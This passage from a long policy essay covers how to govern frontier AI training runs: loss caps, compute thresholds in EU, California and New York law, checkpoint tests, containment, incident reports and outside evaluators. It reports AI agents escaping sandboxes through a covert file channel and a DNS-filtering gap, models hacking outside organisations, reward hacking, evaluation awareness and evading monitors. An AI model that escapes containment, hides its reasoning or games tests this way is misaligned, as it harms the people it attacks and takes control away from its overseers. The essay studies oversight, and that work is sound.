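Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that can never write the letter Z. If the test text contains a Z, the model gives the right token a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite, even though it could still be extremely capable.

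A much smaller distortion would be enough to get around a limit. A model with a loss of 0.70 would be inside the range where Pachocki expects new abilities. If something in its training cut the probability of the right token a thousandfold for 1 percent of tokens, its average loss would rise by 0.01 × 6.9, or about 0.07, to 0.77, which is slightly worse than GPT-6.2 Astra. If those lower probabilities came from a formatting quirk, post-training could easily remove it.

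Kaplan argues that overall ability is harder to disguise than loss, because customers pay for ability rather than for low loss. To get a lower score on a capability index, a company must make its product worse or misreport the results, which an audit could catch. The argument is strongest for products on sale. If a company uses a model only internally, no customers can notice that it performs better than its reported score. The company could test it with a poor prompt or too little time, and the low score would look genuine.

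An evaluator could try to undo distortions in a model's loss by briefly training a copy of the model on text similar to the test text before measuring. This applies elicitation to loss, since a developer's reported loss only shows that the model can predict at least that well. The extra training should correct a formatting mismatch, but could easily miss subtler changes.

### Would a cap make training riskier?

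Kaplan's third objection is that if a limit stopped companies from improving pretraining, they would apply much more RL to smaller, cheaper base models instead. They might even move ordinary next-token prediction into the RL stage, where the limit wouldn't count it.

He thinks this would be more dangerous because it would encourage reward hacking. Anthropic uses thousands of RL environments, which are sets of automatically scored tasks. Intense training in a faulty environment can teach a model to pursue the score instead of the task. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents.

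Kaplan also published scores from an automated audit of four models that went through post-training at about the same time. A lower score means less misaligned behaviour. As the base models got larger and stronger, the score fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, 机器之心 reports. He attributes this to better base models learning the intended lesson from alignment training more readily.

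He calls this evidence preliminary, and it is weak support for his argument. Fable 5.2 had the highest score for evaluation awareness, so it may have behaved better partly because it detected the test, as it seems to have done in peralice's cheating experiment. The comparison also covers only four models, which differ in more than loss. The main problem is that the base model changes across the comparison. Testing Kaplan's prediction would require giving a small base model progressively more RL until it matched a larger one on ability, then comparing how the two behave.

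There is also evidence that lower loss makes models harder to monitor. draganover (2026) argues in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* that as base models improve, finished models can do more work without writing down their reasoning, which many companies read to catch bad behaviour. Other changes can add to the problem. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reportedly runs text through the same layers repeatedly, which gives it more room to work out an answer before writing anything.

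Kaplan acknowledges much of this. OpenAI has found that models can do more tasks without written reasoning as loss falls, and that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning has become somewhat less readable. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 is also better than earlier models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning when asked to. But Kaplan expects monitoring models to improve along with the models they monitor, and thinks that restricting pretraining while leaving RL unrestricted would be the greater risk.

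That is a judgement, and neither side has enough evidence to settle it. Heavier RL may make bad behaviour more common, and lower loss may make it harder to notice. A cap on loss alone would make bad behaviour easier to notice, but there might be more of it. The link between loss and monitoring also supports Pachocki's position, for reasons unrelated to forecasting models' abilities. His milestones concern how well people can understand and monitor models, and if falling loss makes that harder, it makes sense to let monitoring catch up before loss falls further.

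### What Kaplan would add

Kaplan doesn't want to discard loss. He calls it an excellent research tool, and considers it a much better guide to ability than training compute, the measure that several laws use. His main worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, without human oversight. He would therefore keep loss as an early warning and, as 机器之心 describes the plan, track several other things:

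- the finished model's overall ability, using an index like Anthropic's
- its ability to evade monitoring, using tests designed for that purpose
- how much AI is speeding up AI research, and how much of that work still involves people.

Outside evaluators working inside the companies would test unreleased models. The extra measurements would also fit a proposal from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a waiting period before a new model helps with AI research.

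These measures avoid the first objection. An index score would have ranked o3 above GPT-4.5, and a measure of research speed would capture gains from RL, better tools or any other source. These measures also match the danger more closely, since it makes sense to measure acceleration if the fear is that AI will accelerate its own development.

These measures have the weaknesses of tests, though. An index can saturate, and a model that detects signs of an evaluation may hide its ability to evade monitoring. Faster research is hard to attribute to a model, because the company may also have hired more people or bought more chips. And since RL comes last, nobody can calculate the full index score until the model exists and most of the money is spent. A limit based on that score could therefore restrict a model's use but not prevent its training.

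Loss can trigger a pause earlier, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) highlights Anthropic's point that companies could spend a pause in training finding better ways to train. Once the limit was lowered, they might then pass through several levels of loss quickly, leaving less time to study the models at each one. To prevent that, an agreement would have to limit how far loss can fall in one step as well as how low it can go.

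## Do rules based on computing power still catch the right training runs?

Government rules for large training runs have mostly relied on training compute instead of loss, although Kaplan considers compute a much worse guide to ability. But a developer can calculate compute before a run starts, and outsiders can roughly check the figure if they know what hardware the developer used.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

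The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that it isn't feasible to list the abilities a law should cover, because these models have too wide a variety of abilities and uses. They call compute an imperfect proxy but the most suitable measure for now. Compute combines a model's size and the amount of its training data into one number, which developers can estimate fairly easily.

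The computation needed to train a language model, measured in operations, is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

Meta's Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

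6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta knew both numbers when it planned the run, so it could have calculated that the run would pass 10^25 FLOP, the EU's main threshold, about a quarter of the way through.

The Commission also accepts an estimate based on hardware. This multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they run, their top speed and the share of that speed they reach. For example, 16,000 chips with a top speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, running for 70 days at 40 percent of that speed, also perform about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. An inspector who knows how many chips a company used and for how long can use this method to check the company's figure.

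The estimate is harder for the many recent models that are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Suppose one has a trillion parameters, uses 40 billion of them at a time and trains on 15 trillion tokens. Counting all the parameters gives 9 × 10^25 FLOP, but counting only those in use gives 3.6 × 10^24, which is closer to the work the chips do. The EU threshold of 10^25 lies between the two. The Commission limits the formula to certain dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, and accepts estimates within 30 percent. A run reported at 8 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore be just over the threshold.

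### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act has two tiers. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into pictures or video. It makes exceptions for models that do only one thing, such as transcribing speech. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk, meaning risk of harm on a large scale. Chinchilla, at 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, would be in the first tier, and the Llama model is in the second.

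Every company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training data, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. Makers of openly released models must do so too. For models on the market before August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply. Outsiders can learn from a summary what kinds of text a developer used, but they are very unlikely to learn about a few hundred planted documents that the developer hasn't noticed.

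Companies whose models pose systemic risk have extra duties. They must test the models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents, protect the models from theft, and notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The Commission expects companies to estimate compute before the large pretraining run begins, so it can learn about a run before anyone knows what the model will be able to do.

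A company whose model is over the threshold can argue that the model isn't among the most advanced, and can support this with forecasts of test scores. The Commission won't accept planned safeguards as a reason to exempt a model. The burden of proof is on the company, so if nobody can forecast the model's abilities well, the model is still presumed to be among the most advanced.

These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine companies up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The threshold is still 10^25 in the official text (European Commission, *Article 51*, current as of 27 July 2026), though the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations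 under the AI Act* describes the figure as "currently under review".

### What California and New York require

The American thresholds are ten times higher. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set one at 10^26 operations and another for data centres able to perform 10^20 operations a second, as Caputo recounts. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but two states have since put the 10^26 figure into law.

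California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. According to the legislative analysis in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), developers of the most advanced models must adopt and publish protocols for reducing catastrophic risks. The law also protects whistleblowers and sets up a way to report critical safety incidents.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would revise it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that the state's financial regulator will have broad powers to write further rules. The original act applied only to models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety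 Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the final version covers the same models as California's law.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Further test for the heaviest duties | None | Annual revenue above $500 million | Annual revenue above $500 million |
| Largest penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
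| Status in December 2026 | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | In force | In force from 1 January 2027 |

Amendments added the revenue test to New York's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The test spares small companies, which may struggle to afford compliance, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no products on sale yet could train one of the world's strongest models and avoid the heaviest duties.

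Both state laws also face federal opposition. A December 2025 executive order tells federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

### Which compute counts

All three laws count more than pretraining compute. California's SB 53 adds the compute for any fine-tuning, RL or other material modification to that of the original run, and New York follows the same definition. The EU act refers to "cumulative" compute. In January 2025, Caputo thought regulators would have to read that word quite broadly to cover reasoning models. The Commission's guidelines, published six months later, adopt much of that broad reading. Their general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's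 abilities, in particular any that directly updates its parameters.

They should also count the computing power used to generate private training data, even data they throw away. This matters for RL, where a model may make many attempts for each one it learns from. Suppose the Llama model generated a trillion tokens of attempts and the developer trained it on the best tenth. Generating the attempts would take about 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP, and the training would take about 2.4 × 10^23. A developer who counted only the training would report less than a quarter of the total.

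The exclusions leave a larger gap. Developers needn't count failed experiments, safety testing or the training of separate models that grade answers in RL. They also needn't count the compute used to train a "parent" model in distillation, where a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. A company could train a parent with 10^26 FLOP, keep it unreleased and sell a student model trained with 3 × 10^24. The student might have many of its parent's abilities, but the EU would not presume that it posed a systemic risk.

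Rules based on compute also do little to cover changes that other companies make to a model. In the EU, someone who modifies another company's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the original compute. For the Llama model, that is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Fine-tuning it on 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each would take about 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly 500,000 times less. Yet fine-tuning models on insecure code at that scale made them misbehave in unrelated conversations, and a few hundred steps of fine-tuning can typically undo a model's safeguards. The rule spares thousands of small developers paperwork, but it leaves out some changes that matter a lot for safety.

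### Does the law apply before release?

The AI Act doesn't apply to "any research, testing or development activity" before a model goes on the market or into service. This exemption was disputed in the summer of 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model broke into three outside organisations during testing.

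The Commission's AI Office decided that the documents both companies had volunteered were insufficient and sent formal requests for information. It asked, among other things, whether models run in environments they can't break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

Barry Scannell, a lawyer at the firm William Fry, said that the act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that its drafters never imagined agents escaping from tests. An unnamed Commission official agreed that the Commission won't enforce the act during testing, but argued that it becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites Euronews for both statements and adds that the Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

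As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. Formal investigations could open in December or be delayed until January, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

The exemption is limited because some duties begin during development. The legal publisher LexisNexis lists notification, documenting training and testing, and reducing the sources of systemic risk. The Commission also says that a model's life legally begins with its large pretraining run. The act may also cover models that a company keeps to itself. Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, argues that the act can apply once a company deploys a system internally. The Commission takes a similar view of models used in internal processes that are essential for a product or service sold to others.

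Still, a company could train a model above the threshold and use it only for research. Even on the Commission's reading, the law would then do little until something went wrong outside the laboratory. That is a serious weakness if abilities are hard to forecast, because a developer knows least about a new model when first testing it. The Commission can learn from a compute threshold that such a model is coming, but the threshold can't determine what the Commission may do about the model before release.

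### A first filter or a false comfort

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, two AI governance researchers, gave the main defence of these rules in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk. But it correlates with a model's ability, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. Heim and Koessler think no other measure combines these advantages as well. They would use a threshold as a first filter to decide which models deserve a closer look. Crossing it would trigger notification, testing and risk assessment, and the results would determine which precautions a developer has to take.

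Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that compute thresholds, as governments were using them, were shortsighted and likely to fail. She wrote that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing, and that lawmakers who rely on compute overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at which scale.

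Her last point is well supported, but it is a weaker objection to a filter than it may seem. Heim and Koessler's filter can work without anyone knowing which abilities appear at 10^25 FLOP. If anything, the difficulty of forecasting is a reason to have a filter that doesn't depend on forecasts. But dangerous models need to fall mostly above the threshold, because those below it may never be examined closely. The developer of a harmless model above it just has to do some paperwork and testing.

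Older models already gave some reason for concern about these rules. Chinchilla beat Gopher with the same compute, and a version of PaLM did better than chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3 had failed despite using more compute. At the time, developers could reply that the best models nearly always came from some of the largest training runs.

### GPT-5 and the missing compute

That reply became harder to make in 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year, even though GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search. Every earlier GPT had used more compute than the one before. The exact figures are uncertain, but Epoch AI considers it very likely that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5.

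It attributes this to post-training. Until about September 2024, developers typically used a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for everything after it. New methods for training models to reason then made post-training much more productive. Epoch AI estimates that these methods could cut the pretraining compute needed for a given level of performance to roughly a tenth. In its example, a developer spending $2 million on post-training could cut pretraining spending from $200 million to $20 million and get the same performance. The tenfold figure is rough, is based on limited data, and varies from test to test.

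If the tenfold reduction in training compute applied to the Llama model, a developer could match its performance with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. That is below the EU's legal threshold, so the EU's presumption would no longer apply.

Compute rules would treat GPT-5 differently from GPT-4.5 only if a threshold lay between the amounts of compute used to train them. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its compute. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at around 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so most of those models would have used less than 6 × 10^25. The EU threshold would have caught any that used at least half as much compute as GPT-4, but the thresholds in California and New York would have missed nearly all of them. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute but did not clearly beat its competitors.

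The American laws may still cover the companies, however, because anyone who has trained one model above 10^26 operations is a frontier developer, and some duties, such as publishing a safety protocol, apply to the company. Other duties, such as publishing a report when releasing a model, apply only to models above the threshold, so they would not cover a strong model below it.

Epoch AI expected the anomaly to be temporary. By one estimate, developers had been increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at one percent of pretraining compute would match it in eight months, and each further increase would then require a much larger total budget. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. All three laws count RL compute, which matters a great deal if it has grown anything like that fast,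 because a law that covered only pretraining could now miss half of a run's compute or more.

None of the three counts the compute used to run a finished model. Letting a model reason for longer can make it considerably more capable, and Mythos Preview was still improving at hacking when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens. For a model the size of Llama 3.1's largest, generating that many tokens takes at least 8 × 10^19 FLOP, or about 1/470,000 of the compute used to train the Llama model. Even if a law counted this compute, a single attempt would barely change the total. A threshold on training compute can therefore identify the model without measuring how much more a determined user could get out of it.

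### Should the threshold go up or down?

As chips improve and budgets grow, more ordinary models cross a fixed compute threshold. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (April 2026) wrote that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP within months, and that the Commission hadn't committed to updating the threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. Better methods, meanwhile, let models below the threshold do things that once took far more compute.

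*EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted to raise the threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Raising it would let regulators concentrate on fewer models but would also exempt more of the capable models trained with relatively little computing power.

Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on the danger. For hacking, it may be enough to watch the strongest models and let the threshold rise with them, since defenders can use last year's models to find the flaws that last year's models can exploit. But knowledge that helps someone make a biological weapon doesn't become much safer when a stronger model comes out. If better methods let a model acquire that knowledge with a tenth of the compute, the threshold would have to fall tenfold to keep catching such models.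 The EU defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models available, so its bar rises as those models improve.

A single number can't do both jobs, which is a good reason to add other measures. Hooker recommended thresholds that change as the field does and a risk index that combines compute with other information about a model. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI model developers see EU rules become clearer with scientific studies* that the Commission's research arm has published studies proposing both a series of thresholds for systemic risk and behavioural tests of whether a model has changed enough to count as new. Caputo would have regulators track data, new algorithms and the compute used to run models, require more openness from developers, and build their own expertise.

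The AI Act already permits much of this. The Commission can change the threshold and add benchmarks without new legislation. It can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. But LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that made reviewing the compute threshold a priority for 2026 and postponed work on the systemic-risk criteria.

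Other triggers also become available later than compute. Loss can be measured only once training is under way, unless the developer forecasts it, and a benchmark score requires a model good enough to test. Compute is the only one of these measures that can alert a regulator to a run before the developer has spent the money, so Heim and Koessler's case for using it as a first filter still holds. Hooker was right that the relation between compute and risk would shift, and it shifted within about a year. To catch a strong model trained with less compute than the threshold, the Commission would have to use its power of designation. It would first have to find out that the model exists, because the developer has no duty to notify it of a run below the threshold.

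## How can a training run be governed when its result is unknown?

Large training runs last for weeks or months, so the developer can proceed in stages and check the results of each stage before starting the next.

In 2023, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* already recommended that companies assess risks, set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific safeguards at each threshold, and be ready to pause development if those safeguards aren't in place.

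### Before the run

A developer can forecast some abilities reasonably well if there is a test for them and smaller models have begun to show them. The developer can then use those forecasts in a risk assessment to decide which safeguards to prepare. For abilities that are harder to forecast, the developer can write a conditional rule, such as "if a model can do this, we will add that safeguard," which doesn't require predicting when a model will gain the ability.

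Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company won't release a model that reaches a level called High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches Critical, the company also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI decided that its unreleased model Astra might be Critical for hacking, and began monitoring all use of Astra with tools. It confirmed the rating on 1 September. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model, given the right tools and access, could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

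A rule written in advance did take effect while a model was still in development, but it doesn't cover abilities that nobody listed. The threshold can also be in the wrong place. The research model that broke into Hugging Face in July caused what Altman called OpenAI's most severe incident, but it didn't trigger the strictest rule because Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical. OpenAI's leaders can also reject the safeguards that its internal safety group recommends.

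### Tests at checkpoints

Training runs that use the same recipe can produce different models. A developer can account for this by testing checkpoints, the copies it saves partway through training, because these tests measure the model it is training rather than the recipe's typical result. The developer can also set a stopping rule, which defines the test result that will halt the run. Choosing the rule before training helps because, halfway through, the developer has already spent a lot of money and its staff have reasons to explain away a bad result.

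A rule for stopping training has to allow for what the model may learn before the next test. Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if it completes a ten-step cyberattack half the time, and sets the stopping point at 20 percent to leave a safety margin. A model that gets each step right 85 percent of the time will complete the attack 19.7 percent of the time, so training continues. If its reliability per step rises to 93 percent by the next test, it will complete the attack 48 percent of the time, and almost the whole margin will be gone.

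Testing more often narrows that gap but produces more false alarms. With 20 checkpoints and a 2 percent chance of a false alarm at each, the chance of at least one during the run is 33 percent. Requiring a second, independent test to agree before stopping reduces that to under 1 percent. However, if each test detects a real problem only half the time, requiring both to detect it lowers the chance of stopping at any given checkpoint from 50 to 25 percent. For a severe danger, pausing first and running the second test during the pause makes more sense.

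In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues for testing early because some of the harm can happen before there is a finished model. It points out that a test of the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model used inside the company might also try to tamper with its successor.

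Checkpoint tests still have the usual weaknesses of tests, including poor elicitation and models that suspect they are being tested.

### Containment during the run

Containment limits what a model can reach while it trains, whatever abilities it develops. The usual method is a sandbox, a closed computing environment where the model can run programs without touching other systems. A model in a sandbox can do much less damage with abilities nobody thought to test. But the sandbox has to withstand the model's attempts to get out, so the developer still has to forecast how good the model will be at hacking.

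In July, AI agents got out of OpenAI's sandbox during a hacking test, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese report on the company's safeguards. OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents from one another, but they exchanged messages by writing files to an internal service that supplied software components. They then reached the internet through the same service. The service became unstable and stopped working on 4 July, and OpenAI began treating the matter as a security incident the next day.

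OpenAI now trains its frontier models without internet access and isolates them in three layers: a sandbox, a virtual machine that separates the work from the underlying computer, and a barrier around the whole cluster. Teams of its strongest models repeatedly try to break through these layers. The company says research needs strict containment partly because research experiments can be larger than anything a customer would run. It once had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow.

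Monitoring is a backup in case containment fails. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that check a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower, more expensive automated investigators. These examine the model's actions and, where available, its written reasoning. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of running the monitored models, though the figure varies a lot between training and evaluation jobs.

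Containment can't correct what a model has learned. A model that has picked up a backdoor or a tendency to cheat will still have it when containment ends.

### The pause in September

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent was practising search tasks in a training run. Its internet traffic was supposed to go to a stored copy of the web. According to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, the agent used its search tool, then tried and failed to reach a search engine directly. It eventually found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that matches website names to network addresses, and used that gap to send questions to a public chatbot.

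| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| Within 15 minutes of the escape | The monitoring system raised an alert |
| 3 minutes after the alert | A person began to investigate |
| About 2.5 hours later | OpenAI stopped the run |
| 25 September | OpenAI announced a wider pause |
| 1 October | The pause ended |

The wider pause covered training, evaluation and any use of tools by OpenAI's most capable models, but ChatGPT and the company's other public services kept running. OpenAI dates the pause from 20 September. However, the company says in its incident report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), that it stopped the affected run and "subsequently decided" to pause the rest. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates that decision to 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed separate incidents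 in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on government websites. If that date is right, other runs may have continued for several days after the escape.

The response was also slower than OpenAI's own rule seemed to require. A month earlier, the company had written that it expected staff to pause the activity if they couldn't conclusively show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was a false alarm. This run continued for about 2.5 hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a kill switch failed, which would help explain the delay.

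OpenAI then added blocks at two independent layers, and its systems now stop a job automatically when they detect that a model has reached the internet. A central control system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researchers didn't include a stop function in their programs. If the control system fails, the models stop too. If the same escape happened again and monitoring took the full 15 minutes to detect it, the escape would last about 16 minutes instead of more than two hours. Nearly all of that time would be spent on detection, so cutting off output faster than 35 seconds would help very little.

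The affected run never resumed. OpenAI said it would start a new one with more alignment training, even though the old run had already penalised this kind of escape. Test results from the old model may not apply to the new one.

The episode is good evidence that a company can stop training midway. OpenAI lost about eleven days of work on its strongest models, customers noticed nothing, and the company told reporters it expected to pause again. But this was an easy case, because the breach was unambiguous and the agent was only trying to get help with a search task. A pause over a worrying but unclear test result would be harder to justify, especially with a competitor close behind. OpenAI paused because something had already gone wrong, not because the run had crossed a limit on compute, loss or test scores. The same delay in responding could have been very harmful if the agent had been attacking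 something.

### A safety case before wider use

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators in aviation and nuclear power already write them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published while the pause was still in force, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier RL run. It describes full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of ability brings complexity that is hard to anticipate.

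OpenAI's safety case for the September run assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did. Only the second assumption was true. Because OpenAI had written both down, it could identify and fix the part of its argument that had failed. The delay in stopping the run suggests that the argument also needed a third assumption, that staff would act quickly on an alert.

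The argument is strongest if the safeguards fail independently. Suppose containment fails in one run out of a hundred, and monitoring misses one escape in a hundred. If these failures are independent, both will happen in one run out of 10,000. But if a tenth of the escapes involve a skill that also lets the model evade monitoring, both will happen in about one run out of 900. A developer would need to know a lot about the model to rule out such a skill, and it lacks that kind of knowledge when a model is new.

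A safety case handles known risks well and helps expose weak assumptions, but people can't list assumptions they haven't noticed making. Cotra thinks much of the discussion about verifying safety cases is premature, because companies don't usually make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. She also thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead.

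The move from research to internal use matters most because that is when the model leaves its sandbox. Employees at OpenAI can then connect it to the internet, the company's messages and its source code. Before this move, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and how easily it can be monitored, partly by replaying records of real programming work. The legal requirements are more limited at this stage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies with California's law and the EU act, applies to released models. It covers internal use only in some cases, for risks from models getting around oversight.

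### Reporting what went wrong

Incident reports deal with surprises that other measures failed to catch. OpenAI says it investigates any failed safeguard, even if no harm resulted, and discloses the case when possible and appropriate. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and if staff disagree about publishing it, the internal safety group decides. Once an incident is published, other developers can look for the same flaw in their own systems.

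Incident reporting depends on somebody noticing the incident. 北京商报 reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 records of hacking evaluations in July and August and found three escapes, and that two of the affected organisations hadn't noticed anything until Anthropic told them. A random sample of 3,000 of those records would have had only about a 6 percent chance of including any of the three escapes. Reporting is also of little use if the first incident is catastrophic.

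### Evaluators inside the companies

All of these checks depend on the company reporting them truthfully and noticing its own mistakes. In September 2026, Amodei and Altman each promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's.

Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it shows the evidence to outsiders who can report their conclusions. It began with METR, six of whose employees now have equipment, workspace and access to internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove certain sensitive details (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

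A developer can redact much of the evidence behind an outside assessment. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely state their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying the details could speed up other AI developers. That may well be true, and METR could at least disclose that the redactions mattered. But readers still have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

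OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the plans. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run so far, using saved checkpoints and monitoring records, and can set its own priorities within the agreed limits. Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal workings, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training. The other two have published their terms in some detail:

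| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months, six people | Six weeks |
| Subject | Whether models try to undermine the company's control, and whether anyone would detect it | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception and similar behaviour |
| Redactions | OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may ask to remove intellectual property and other non-public information |
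| Further limit | Can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently | Can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |

Apollo Research and Transluce can both tell the public how the restrictions affected their conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right essential. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It also says that Transluce's access isn't comparable to an employee's.

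Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say OpenAI has fallen well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that the evaluators can't read the company's internal messages and that only two of the groups seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

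The ban on publishing results about internal models seems more concerning than the missing messages. OpenAI never planned to release the research model mainly responsible for the July break-in. Under Transluce's terms, an evaluator who found a serious problem in a model like that could tell the board's committee but not the public. None of these evaluators can stop a run. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if the findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

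### Who should be able to stop a run?

Three American proposals would give that power to different people. Amodei outlined one in a November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced another, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September. The third, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is an agreement with the AI companies.

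| | White House accord | Amodei's plan | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary pledge | Proposed legislation | Bill, not passed |
| Main demands | Companies work with independent outside auditors or evaluators | Risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next | A pause in advanced development, and a ban on superintelligence and on systems with listed "precursor" traits |
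| Who could stop a run | The company | The government, if it judges the training risky | Congress, through the ban itself |

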